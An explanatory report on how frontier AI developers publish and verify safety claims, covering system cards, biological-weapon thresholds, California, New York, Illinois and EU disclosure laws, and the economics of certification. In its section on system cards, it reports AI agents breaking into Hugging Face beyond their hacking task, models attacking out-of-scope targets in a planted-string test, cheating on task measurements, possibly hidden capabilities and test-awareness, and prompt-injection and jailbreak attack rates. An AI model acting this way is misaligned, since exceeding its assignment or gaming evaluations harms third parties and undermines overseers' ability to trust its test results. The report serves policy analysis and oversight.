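# Certification and Disclosure of Frontier AI Developers' Safety Claims

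## What is claimed, published and checked

Developers of frontier models, which are artificial intelligence models near the limit of current capability, publish claims about them. Laws in California, New York and Illinois set the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. A claim is any statement by a developer about a model's capabilities, risks or safeguards, or about the developer's own conduct. Very few people outside the developer can test these claims, but many act on them. A relying party is a company that buys a model, an insurer, an investor, a journalist or a regulator who acts on a claim without checking it.

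Most claims appear in safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework sets out the developer's rules for assessing severe risks and responding to given levels of danger. A system card accompanies a model's release and covers the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

The system card descends from the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in a paper posted in 2018. A model card was to be a short document in which whoever released a model stated its intended uses and measured performance. Safety frameworks followed in 2023, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pledged to hold back certain models until it had safety measures capable of constraining them (Perrigo, 2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. The first statutes, including California's SB 53, came in 2025. *Trust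 but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, says that SB 53's approach is to trust companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to verify what the companies say. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. In 2026 legislators turned to audits, and California's SB 813 lets the state designate independent organisations to assess AI systems.

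Over the same years, some claims became harder to make. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training trying to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it turned on stricter protections as a precaution. Anthropic still makes a claim about biological weapons, but for a higher threshold.

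### One claim, from test to purchase

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, is for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both configurations states that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the company's "CB-2" threshold. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon from beginning to end.

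Anthropic wrote that threshold, against which its own models are assessed, and has since reworded it. The earlier wording concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic called the change a clarification.

The raw results are largely human opinions. Anthropic had specialists develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and grade its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could supply). The biologists' median grade was 2. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4, which supports the claim, but there are so few graders that one person's view can change the overall result a lot.

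Another exercise fits the claim less well. Five teams of PhD biologists and experts in using language models had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams had plant-disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. The threshold concerns a model substituting for scarce expertise, and this result comes close to that. However, the task was defensive, there was only one scenario, and the specialists kept a modest edge because they noticed technical problems that the model had missed.

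At this stage, Anthropic's staff have the session records, the grades and the results from several versions of the model. Each expert knows about their own sessions, and the public has none of this information.

The system card partly changes that, because in it Anthropic publishes the grades, the grading scale and its reasons for the finding: weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration, and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic says it holds the judgement "with some uncertainty". Readers can now dispute the inference, but they still cannot see the sessions behind the grades. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of developers, points out that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether a developer softened or withheld bad findings.

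The phrase "does not cross" is also a weaker assurance than it may seem. In June 2026 Anthropic reached the same finding for the previous model, Mythos 5, but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Both statements can be true, because a model can greatly help a weapons team without being able to replace its leading specialist.

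The biological claim had limited outside checking. External experts sat on the panels, and outside organisations wrote or helped to run several of the tests, but Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house and names no outside body that examined the CB-2 conclusion as a whole. For its claim about automated AI research, Anthropic did bring in METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, and it reports that METR's findings were consistent with its own.

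METR does not always agree with developers. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section with access to non-public material and concluded in its original review that the report did not adequately support that claim.

An outside tester knows more than the public but less than the developer, and how much it knows depends on its access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models, says it discloses which configurations it could use, states publicly when its access was insufficient, and reports whether it took funding for the work. These disclosures matter because developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information, as Brundage and colleagues note.

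Anthropic (2026) summarises the card on its Transparency Hub, a web page with a brief entry for each model. The summary of the CB-2 finding for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is a few lines long. It includes the main weaknesses but omits the words about uncertainty and the exercise in which generalists nearly matched specialists. The same page has an entry for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model that Anthropic tested for chemical and biological risk with automated tests only. Its CB-2 finding rests largely on Anthropic's estimate that Haiku 5.5 is less able in this field than Mythos 5.1 and several other models, none of which meets the threshold. If the judgement on the stronger models is wrong, the one on Haiku 5.5 loses its main support.

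Suppose a drug company is choosing a model for its laboratories, and its purchasing manager reads only the Hub entry. She knows how her scientists will use the model, which Anthropic does not, but she will not learn that the graders disagreed or that Anthropic named no outside reviewer of the conclusion. She may also assume that a reassuring result about weapons means the model is reliable for biology. Anthropic reports in the full card that expert reviewers found scaling errors of an order of magnitude and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. These faults help keep the model below the threshold, but they are also the kind a laboratory should worry about.

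### Disclosure, evaluation, audit and certificate

Companies and journalists often use these four words as if they meant roughly the same thing. Applied to the CB-2 claim, they come apart.

| Term | Meaning | For the CB-2 claim |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer publishes a claim, usually with some of the evidence | Anthropic prints its finding and the experts' grades in the system card |
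| Outside evaluation | People who do not work for the developer test the model | The external panel members did this in part; a biosecurity group that ran and published its own tests would do it fully |
| Audit | An independent examiner uses non-public evidence to judge whether claims are true and practices meet stated criteria | An auditor would read the session records, ask which results Anthropic left out, and judge whether the finding follows |
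| Certificate | A certifier formally states that a system or organisation met a named standard, within a stated scope and period | A certifier might declare that Anthropic's procedure for assessing biological risk met a given standard for one year |

Verification means any check of a claim against evidence by someone other than the claim's author. Disclosure involves no verification, so a developer can publish two hundred pages of results that no one else has checked.

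An outside evaluation can also measure a model without judging the claim made about it. Brundage and colleagues distinguish measuring a model's properties from confirming that a particular statement about it is true. A tester may report Mythos 5.1's score on a virology test, but somebody still has to decide whether that score is consistent with the claim "does not cross". The audits they propose would do both, with deep access to non-public information, and would state a level of assurance, meaning a grade for how much confidence the work justifies.

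A certificate's scope determines what a reader can conclude from it. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economic research, observes that licensing and credentialing tend to be based on inputs, such as training and staffing, rather than results. A hospital can advertise that most of its doctors are board-certified, but this is only a noisy sign of how its patients fare. A certificate for Anthropic's risk procedure would have the same limit. It could be genuine even if Mythos 5.1 was over the threshold, because a company can follow a sound procedure and still misjudge a model. Certifiers also often publish results on a coarse scale although they hold more precise information, according to *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013), a paper on the economics of certifiers. The drug company could not tell from a bare pass whether the model fell far short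 of the threshold or just short of it.

### The information problem

The developer knows more than the reader at every step from testing to purchase, and some of what it knows would change the reader's mind. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking of dangerous biological content and the logging in these chats. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and flagged 1,197 as high risk, 757 of them from its own teams. Readers of its system cards could not have known about this until the company investigated and published what it found.

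Economists' standard account of what such a gap does to a market comes from George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), which takes the case of used cars, whose sellers know the faults and whose buyers do not. In an invented example, three AI developers make models that would be worth 100, 60 and 20 to a buyer who could see how carefully each developer had worked. The models cost 70, 45 and 10 to make. The buyer cannot tell them apart, so she offers the average value, 60. The most careful developer would lose money at that price and leaves. The average value of the other two models is 40, which is too little for the middle developer, who also leaves. Only the worst model remains, although a buyer who could tell the models apart would have paid more for each than it cost to make. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger in frontier AI, because responsible developers spend more on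 safety while less cautious ones can make similar claims for less money.

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why sellers might disclose their quality voluntarily. If proving quality costs nothing, the best developer does so and gets 100 instead of 60. Buyers then value the two silent developers at 40 on average, so the middle one proves its quality too and gets 60. The last can stay silent, but buyers infer that it is the worst and offer 20. Economists call this process unraveling. Dranove and Jin explain that if it worked in practice, governments would not need to compel disclosure.

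They say it assumes that quality has a single, well-defined dimension, that sellers have complete and private knowledge of their own quality, and that disclosure is free. It also assumes that the seller is either a monopolist or one of several competitors who do not act strategically towards each other. The remaining assumptions are that buyers are all alike, will pay extra for any improvement in quality, and draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing, and that everyone knows the range of quality on the market.

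Several of these fail for a claim about biological weapons. Developers do not fully know their own models, as Anthropic's stated uncertainty shows. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if some sellers have nothing to report, a seller with a bad result can hide among them by staying silent. A developer that publishes no biological test results may have run no tests, or may have disliked the results. Disclosure also costs money, since expert panels must be paid, and published detail about weapons risks may help attackers. If proof costs 25 in the example above, the best developer still pays for it, but the middle one stays silent because it would keep only 35 after proving its quality, against 40 if it says nothing.

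The weakest assumption is probably that buyers will pay more for a safer model. A firm that wants help with its software gains almost nothing from a lower chance that a stranger builds a weapon. The harm falls on other people, so the firm has little reason to pay extra even if it understands the system card perfectly. Disclosure can also hurt a whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, all reluctant to disclose long-term harm because the news would reduce demand for every brand, even though some cigarettes are less harmful than others.

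Unraveling also requires that buyers can verify what sellers disclose, as they can in Grossman's and Milgrom's models. But any developer, careful or careless, could publish the claim "does not cross CB-2" about a threshold it designed itself. A law can require developers to publish, but that alone does not make their claims checkable, and it can discourage testing. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work in which a duty to disclose leads sellers to find out less. For example, a drug company that must publish everything it learns about side effects may choose to run fewer studies.

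## Finding out what a developer must publish

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, California law already required the company to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. The law did not require it to publish the experts' grades or describe the crop-disease exercise. Readers of a system card need to know which parts the law requires, because a developer can drop the rest from its next card without breaking any publication rule.

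Three US states and the European Union have laws on what developers must publish. As of 4 December 2026, California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, but SB 315's safety framework and audit requirements don't apply until 1 January 2028.

### Which duties apply to which developer

What a developer must publish depends on computing power, revenue, place and date. Pell, a company invented for this example, has its offices in California. It began training a model in February 2026 and used 2 × 10^26 operations. Its revenue was $700 million in 2025 and will be higher in 2026. It released the model on 1 October 2026 to users in California, Illinois and the EU, and it plans a major update for March 2027.

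The first thing to check is how much computing power the developer used in training. California's law, as enacted (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025), sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, which covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company that uses 0.9 × 10^26 operations on the first run and 0.2 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning is therefore over the threshold, although neither stage exceeds it alone. New York and Illinois count in the same way. The EU's threshold for its heavier duties is ten times lower, at 10^25, and its basic documentation duties apply to much smaller models. Pell is over all of these thresholds.

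The state laws apply to whoever trains such a model or starts to train one. Pell therefore became a frontier developer in February 2026, when it began a run that it intended to take past 10^26, rather than on the day of release. Companies that only use, host or license other developers' models, or build applications on them, fall outside New York's definition, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's client note *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It is less clear whether the definition covers companies that fine-tune someone else's model, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises them to look at their position more closely.

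In all three states, a frontier developer's obligations depend on whether it is large, meaning that its gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory inside a large corporate group can therefore count as large, and a company's status can change every January. Pell had revenue of $700 million in 2025, so it is large throughout 2026. The EU has no revenue threshold.

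The laws differ most in their geographic reach. SB 53 sets no condition on where a developer offers its model. The RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies only to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The engrossed Illinois bill (the text as it left its first chamber) attaches a similar condition to registration with the state, though not expressly to the other duties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) treats it as a condition for the whole act. The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

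Pell has no users in New York, so it seems to be outside the RAISE Act, provided it does no development there either. But it may struggle to stay outside, because if a Californian customer builds Pell's model into an application that New Yorkers use, the model is arguably operating partly in New York. A later client note, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the three state laws a de facto national standard, since frontier developers will deploy their models in those states and across the country.

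The last things to check are when the model was released and whether it is new. The state laws require a report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, which includes releasing it to a few vetted customers but not giving outside testers access. A model that was on the market before a law took effect needs no report until the developer substantially modifies it.

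None of the three laws defines "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its own safety framework how it decides what counts, so Pell helps determine when its own duty applies. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold owes no framework but still owes a basic report after a substantial modification, so it must interpret the term without a published rule. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 instead treat later versions from the same provider as the same model, whose documentation the provider must keep up to date.

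Outsiders will often be unable to repeat this exercise, because few developers publish their computing totals and many are private companies with no duty to publish their revenue. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year and to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. New York and Illinois offer more help, since both will publish a list of the large developers that have filed a disclosure statement. In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a disclosure statement.

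### Safety frameworks and transparency reports

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters:

- the use of national and international standards and industry best practice
- thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the company assesses them
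- the mitigations that follow from those assessments
- review of the assessments and mitigations before the company releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- the use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- updates to the framework, including the test for a substantial modification
- security for unreleased model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves
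- the handling of critical safety incidents
- internal governance
- risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model getting around oversight.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading control. New York and Illinois use practically the same definition. It doesn't cover the dose errors that mattered to the drug company in the previous section, so a developer could publish everything these laws require about catastrophic risk without mentioning those errors.

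The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so it may change a rule before explaining why. A company that regards a new threshold as a clarification, as Anthropic regarded its rewording of CB-2, could also argue that the change is not material and that it doesn't have to justify it.

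New York's list of topics is the same as California's, but a developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles them. The state can insist on this detail through DIGIT, the office in the Department of Financial Services that runs the law. DIGIT may make rules and consider further publication requirements. SB 53 gives California's agencies no general power of this kind. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks that companies submit, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

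The second public document is the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish by the time it releases a model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework for that model. A system card that contains this information satisfies the law.

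A developer that used no outside evaluators can satisfy the item on third parties by saying so. The passage on third parties in the safety framework is a commitment that the developer describes for itself, as Latham & Watkins point out, and does not require an audit. Of the three states, only Illinois requires one.

Illinois also wants the large developers' summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can more easily verify claims about models. It is not obvious when the transparency report becomes due there. Davis Wright Tremaine listed the framework, the transparency report and several other duties under the date January 2028. In the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, only the framework and the audit carry that date. The text gives no later date for the transparency report, so on this wording the duty begins when the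 act takes effect, on 1 January 2027. During 2027, large developers would therefore have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This will make little difference to companies that already have a framework because of California.

### Reports on internal use

A developer can run a powerful model inside the company for months before anyone outside has access to it. The developer does not have to publish a transparency report during that period because it has not deployed the model. To cover this gap, the state laws require large frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

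A summary is normally due every three months. In California, the developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency. In New York and Illinois, the state must agree to any other schedule. According to National Law Review, New York has set a deadline of 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, so the summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due at the end of April.

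The public will not see these summaries, because all three states exempt them from their public-records laws. The states may not learn much either, because the duty covers a summary of "any assessment" and the laws do not say how often a developer must assess internal use or by what method. The framework has to explain both, so a vague framework could lead to summaries that contain little detail and that nobody outside the government can criticise.

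### The European Union

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep two sets of documents. The first covers the model's training, testing and evaluation, and the provider must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The second goes to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products, and must help them understand what the model can and cannot do. The purchasing manager at the drug company would find this second set more useful than a finding about weapons if her company planned to build a product on the model.

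The provider must publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Under the Commission's July 2025 template, the summary lists the main data collections and, for material scraped from the web, the most heavily used domains. This list is useful to a publisher who suspects that a developer has copied its archive, but it contains almost no information about whether the model is dangerous. The provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

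These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will, and must evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of these models, so outsiders have a way to check which models are covered, which they lack in California.

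Most of the guidance on how a provider should meet these duties is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind every provider. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, while other providers have to show this by their own means. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed all three. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta said it would not sign.

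Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory writes a framework and gives the AI Office the full text within five business days of adopting it. For each model with systemic risk, it also prepares an EU Model Report that describes the model, the company's assessment of the model's risks, the safeguards, the role of outside evaluators, and the reasons for considering release acceptable. The signatory should give the AI Office this report by the time the model reaches the market, but it may take up to 15 more business days if it submits an interim version.

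Signatories have to publish very little of this. The Code asks them to publish summaries of their framework and Model Report only if, and so far as, publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report needs to contain only high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards. The signatory may remove anything that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and it need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe as, or safer than, one already assessed. The European public therefore has a right to less information about a model than the Californian public, even though a European regulator may read far more about it than a Californian regulator does.

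| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; older models by 2 August 2027 |
| Operations in training | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 for systemic-risk duties |
| Revenue line for heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
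| Connection with the place | No test in the text | Developed, deployed or operating partly in the state | Same test, attached to registration | Placed on the EU market |
| Safety framework | Public | Public, "in detail" | Public from 2028 | Code: full text to AI Office, public summary only where necessary |
| Report on release | Public | Public | Public, with machine-readable summaries | Code: Model Report to AI Office, public summary only where necessary |
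| Third-party involvement | Summary of its extent | Summary of its extent | Summary of its extent | Code: described in the Model Report |
| Internal use | Confidential summaries, by default quarterly | Confidential summaries, by default quarterly | Confidential summaries, by default quarterly | No separate quarterly report |
| Training content | Not part of this law | Not part of this law | Not part of this law | Act: public summary |
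| Published list | None | Large developers that have filed | Large developers that have filed | Models with systemic risk |

### What the invented developer owes

Pell's duties, in order of date, are as follows.

- **February 2026.** Pell starts the training run and becomes a large frontier developer under SB 53. It must publish a safety framework and begin sending summaries about internal use to the Office of Emergency Services. It also has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run will pass 10^25 operations.
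- **1 October 2026.** On or before the day of release, Pell publishes a transparency report for California with all four summaries. For the EU it needs its technical documentation, its documents for downstream providers, a copyright policy, the public summary of training content and, as a company from outside the EU, an authorised representative there. If it has signed the safety and security chapter, the AI Office should also have its framework and its Model Report.
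- **1 January 2027.** Pell must have a disclosure statement on file in Illinois and pay a share of the cost of running the law. Its internal-use summaries now go to Illinois as well. It owes Illinois no transparency report for the October release, which came before the act took effect.
- **March 2027.** If the update counts as a substantial modification under Pell's own framework, Pell publishes a new transparency report for California and its first for Illinois. It updates its EU documents in either case.
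- **1 January 2028.** Illinois's framework duty begins, and so does its audit requirement.

Pell has no obligations to New York as long as it doesn't offer its model in the state. If it decides to offer the model there in 2027, it must first file a disclosure statement, and it will need a framework as detailed as New York requires.

Much of the required work overlaps, so one system card can serve all three states. Latham & Watkins expect programmes built for California and New York to need only modest adjustment for Illinois until the audits begin. If a developer followed a federal standard that Illinois had designated as equivalent, the state would treat it as complying with the Illinois act, including the audit requirement. The similar clauses in California and New York cover only incident reporting, so developers would still have to publish what those states require.

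### Redaction

Each of the state laws lets a developer remove information from the documents it publishes when this is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the character of what it removed and justify the removal, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

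Suppose Pell's biology tests used a scenario about a particular virus. Pell could black out the virus's name and the steps of the experiment, and write in their place that it had removed details of a pathogen because they might help an attacker. A reader would then know roughly what was missing and why. Pell would have more trouble justifying the removal of a bad score, since a number alone seldom helps an attacker. It might still claim that the score was a trade secret.

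Nobody has to approve a redaction beforehand. SB 53 does not require Pell to send the full text to any state agency, but Pell must keep it for five years, so it should still exist if the attorney general later brings a case. The auditors that Illinois requires from 2028 will see unredacted versions of the published documents. In the EU, the Code's signatories must keep their documentation for at least ten years, and the AI Office receives the framework and the Model Report without the cuts made for the public. Unlike SB 53, the Code's publication clause does not require companies to tell readers what they took out.

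The redaction rules also have a gap because of the word "summaries". Pell must explain any passage it blacks out of its transparency report. But if it writes a short summary that omits an awkward experiment, it has redacted nothing, so it arguably has nothing to explain. The separate ban on misleading statements may cover the worst omissions, but an ordinary reader can't notice them. Readers therefore have more reason to be suspicious of a brief summary than of a document with visible redactions.

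### Should companies write their own frameworks?

All of these regimes let the developer choose its own thresholds and tests. The case for this starts from the "evidence dilemma" described in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie paper by Ziosi, Singer and others. AI changes so quickly that a legislature that acts early may lock in a bad rule, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies hold much of the technical knowledge, and the government can use the evidence they publish to write better rules later.

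Anthropic's biological claim gives this argument some support, because the threshold in doubt rose so much between 2025 and 2026. A statute that had fixed the test in 2025 would now require one that no longer distinguishes between frontier models, and amending a statute takes much longer than amending a framework.

These frameworks also have more force than the earlier voluntary pledges. A large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, and anyone can read what it committed to do.

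The objection is that a company then sets the test it has to pass. It chooses the threshold, the experiments, the definition of a substantial modification and, in California, the timetable for reporting on internal use. Making the framework binding can make this worse. If Pell promises that no model will go on sale until two outside laboratories have tested it, Pell risks a penalty every time a laboratory is late, whereas it risks very little by promising to "consider external input where appropriate". A cautious lawyer would recommend the second promise, and the public would learn less from it.

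The objection also weakens the argument from evidence. Regulators learn most from results they can compare, and ten companies that each define dangerous biological help differently will not produce results on a common scale. California's legislators seem to have recognized this problem, because the findings at the start of SB 53 call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But the sections that follow prescribe topics without setting a common measure.

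The Carnegie report lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that California still has to make, along with which companies the law should cover, and says the state will need a stronger system for evaluating and assessing AI. The people who worked on the report know the field from the inside, which is an advantage but also a reason to read it with some care. Since then, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, Michael Chen has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, has joined OpenAI.

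Flexibility is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but a much weaker reason to let the developer be the only judge of whether its test was any good. The Carnegie paper answers that government bodies will verify what companies say, but SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to test a model or to demand the unredacted text of a system card. New York's approach looks more promising on this point, because DIGIT can ask for more detail once it has seen what companies write. California's first formal chance to adjust is a Department of Technology report, due by 1 January 2027, on whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer need to change. That review does not cover the content of the frameworks.

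## Writing a system card and judging its claims

Two system cards from September 2026, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra, show how much a card's claims depend on the developer's choice of threats, tests and thresholds. GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical", its highest level, for cyber capability.

Both cards open with a summary of the safety findings. Later chapters cover tests for dangerous capabilities, attempts to defeat the safeguards, and alignment, meaning whether the model does what its developer intends. They include results from outside evaluators among the developer's own. Anthropic's cards leave part of its argument to a separate risk report, which it expects to publish every three to six months.

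### From a threat to a published sentence

The developer begins with a threat, a specific way the model might cause serious harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while working on hard problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test for the same kind of behaviour. OpenAI took the most difficult ExploitGym problems, in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string of text, and planted a second string in the infrastructure around the exercise. A model that stays within its assignment leaves the second string alone, however often it fails to retrieve the first.

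The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. Testers may switch off safeguards, use a version that has not been trained to refuse, write better prompts, supply tools, and allow long runs and repeated attempts. OpenAI ran the planted-string test without its cyber safeguards. At the maximum reasoning setting, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted string in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

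The developer should also set a threshold before the results come in. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for both automated AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that the reworded CB-2 threshold is strictly harder to cross, and notes that Anthropic's own policy calls the change a revision, not a clarification. The new threshold may still be better, but a reader who finds "not crossed" in two successive cards has to check whether both refer to the same threshold.

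Somebody then has to judge what the results mean, and even a plain score can involve judgement. When METR (2026) measured how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the answer depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Other tests stop being useful because the models pass nearly everything. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* makes this complaint about Anthropic's autonomy tests. Once a test stops being useful, developers tend to compare the new model with an older one, so an error about the older model carries over to the new one.

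Last, the developer writes the summary sentence, which most people will read. OpenAI summarizes its alignment tests by saying that "GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". In the chapter itself, OpenAI warns that a zero attack rate on the planted string does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world. It expanded the chapter's warnings six days after release.

### What each kind of claim needs

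A developer can more easily prove that a model has a dangerous capability than that it lacks one. One well-documented break-in shows that a model can break in, but showing that it can't requires evidence that skilled people tried hard to make it succeed. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) stated only that the company could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra. By the release on 3 September, OpenAI stated that Astra met the threshold. The August statement described OpenAI's uncertainty, so only the September one is a claim about what the model can do.

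A claim that a safeguard is strong needs evidence of serious attacks on it. Readers need to know who attacked, for how long, with what knowledge, and whether they faced the version customers use. OpenAI's jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to talk a model out of its refusals, used Astra without the public product's extra filters, so they measure one layer of protection. The number of attempts also matters. In OpenAI's internal tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, Astra resisted 99.79% of the time. Gray Swan, a security company, estimated from its own set of attacks that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time with Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' tests differ, but Gray Swan's measure better reflects the risk in practice because a real attacker can usually try again.

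Remaining risk is the risk left after safeguards are applied, and no single test measures it. The developer has to argue from what the model can do, what it tends to do, who can use it and what would prevent harm. In its August report, Anthropic bases its case about misalignment on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that it has considered the right threats. Anthropic also concedes that hidden capabilities might be stronger than it believes and that models might recognise tests more often than it thinks. Because the case depends on these judgements as well as on test scores, a reader can accept all the scores and still reject the conclusion.

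Claims about the company's own conduct have to be checked against records, because testing the model will not settle them. For example, OpenAI states that it monitors all of Astra's internal use of tools and paused work that did not meet its new controls, which logs could confirm. Developers also get such claims wrong without any apparent wish to deceive. In its November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic first reported that the only data it had trained on from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, was the public training set. It then corrected the card to say that the training data had also included the public test set, and replaced a chart of scores on that set with scores from a semi-private set that it had not trained on. Readers could not have found the mistake about the training data themselves.

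### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic writes that "we treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities", which concern known chemical and biological weapons, "but not CB-2 capabilities", which concern novel ones. By using "treat" in the CB-1 half, Anthropic is describing a decision about precautions. That decision commits it to the expanded biological safeguards it already applies to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic would have broken that commitment if the safeguards were missing. The sentence would still be true, however, if an outsider proved that Opus 5.5 was useless for making known weapons.

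The CB-2 half commits Anthropic to a judgement about Opus 5.5, based on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. The Haiku 5.5 finding also relies on Mythos 5.1. The three "not CB-2" findings therefore depend heavily on one set of expert grades and together provide much less evidence than three independent findings would.

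Anthropic's assessment is that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low". This commits the company to very little. It gives no probability, and it would be hard to prove false because even a serious incident is compatible with a low prior risk. The supporting argument is in the August report, published a month before Opus 5.5 came out. The wording is still informative when compared with earlier cards. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic recalled that it had assessed the alignment risk of Fable 5 as "very low", so its stated confidence had fallen within two months.

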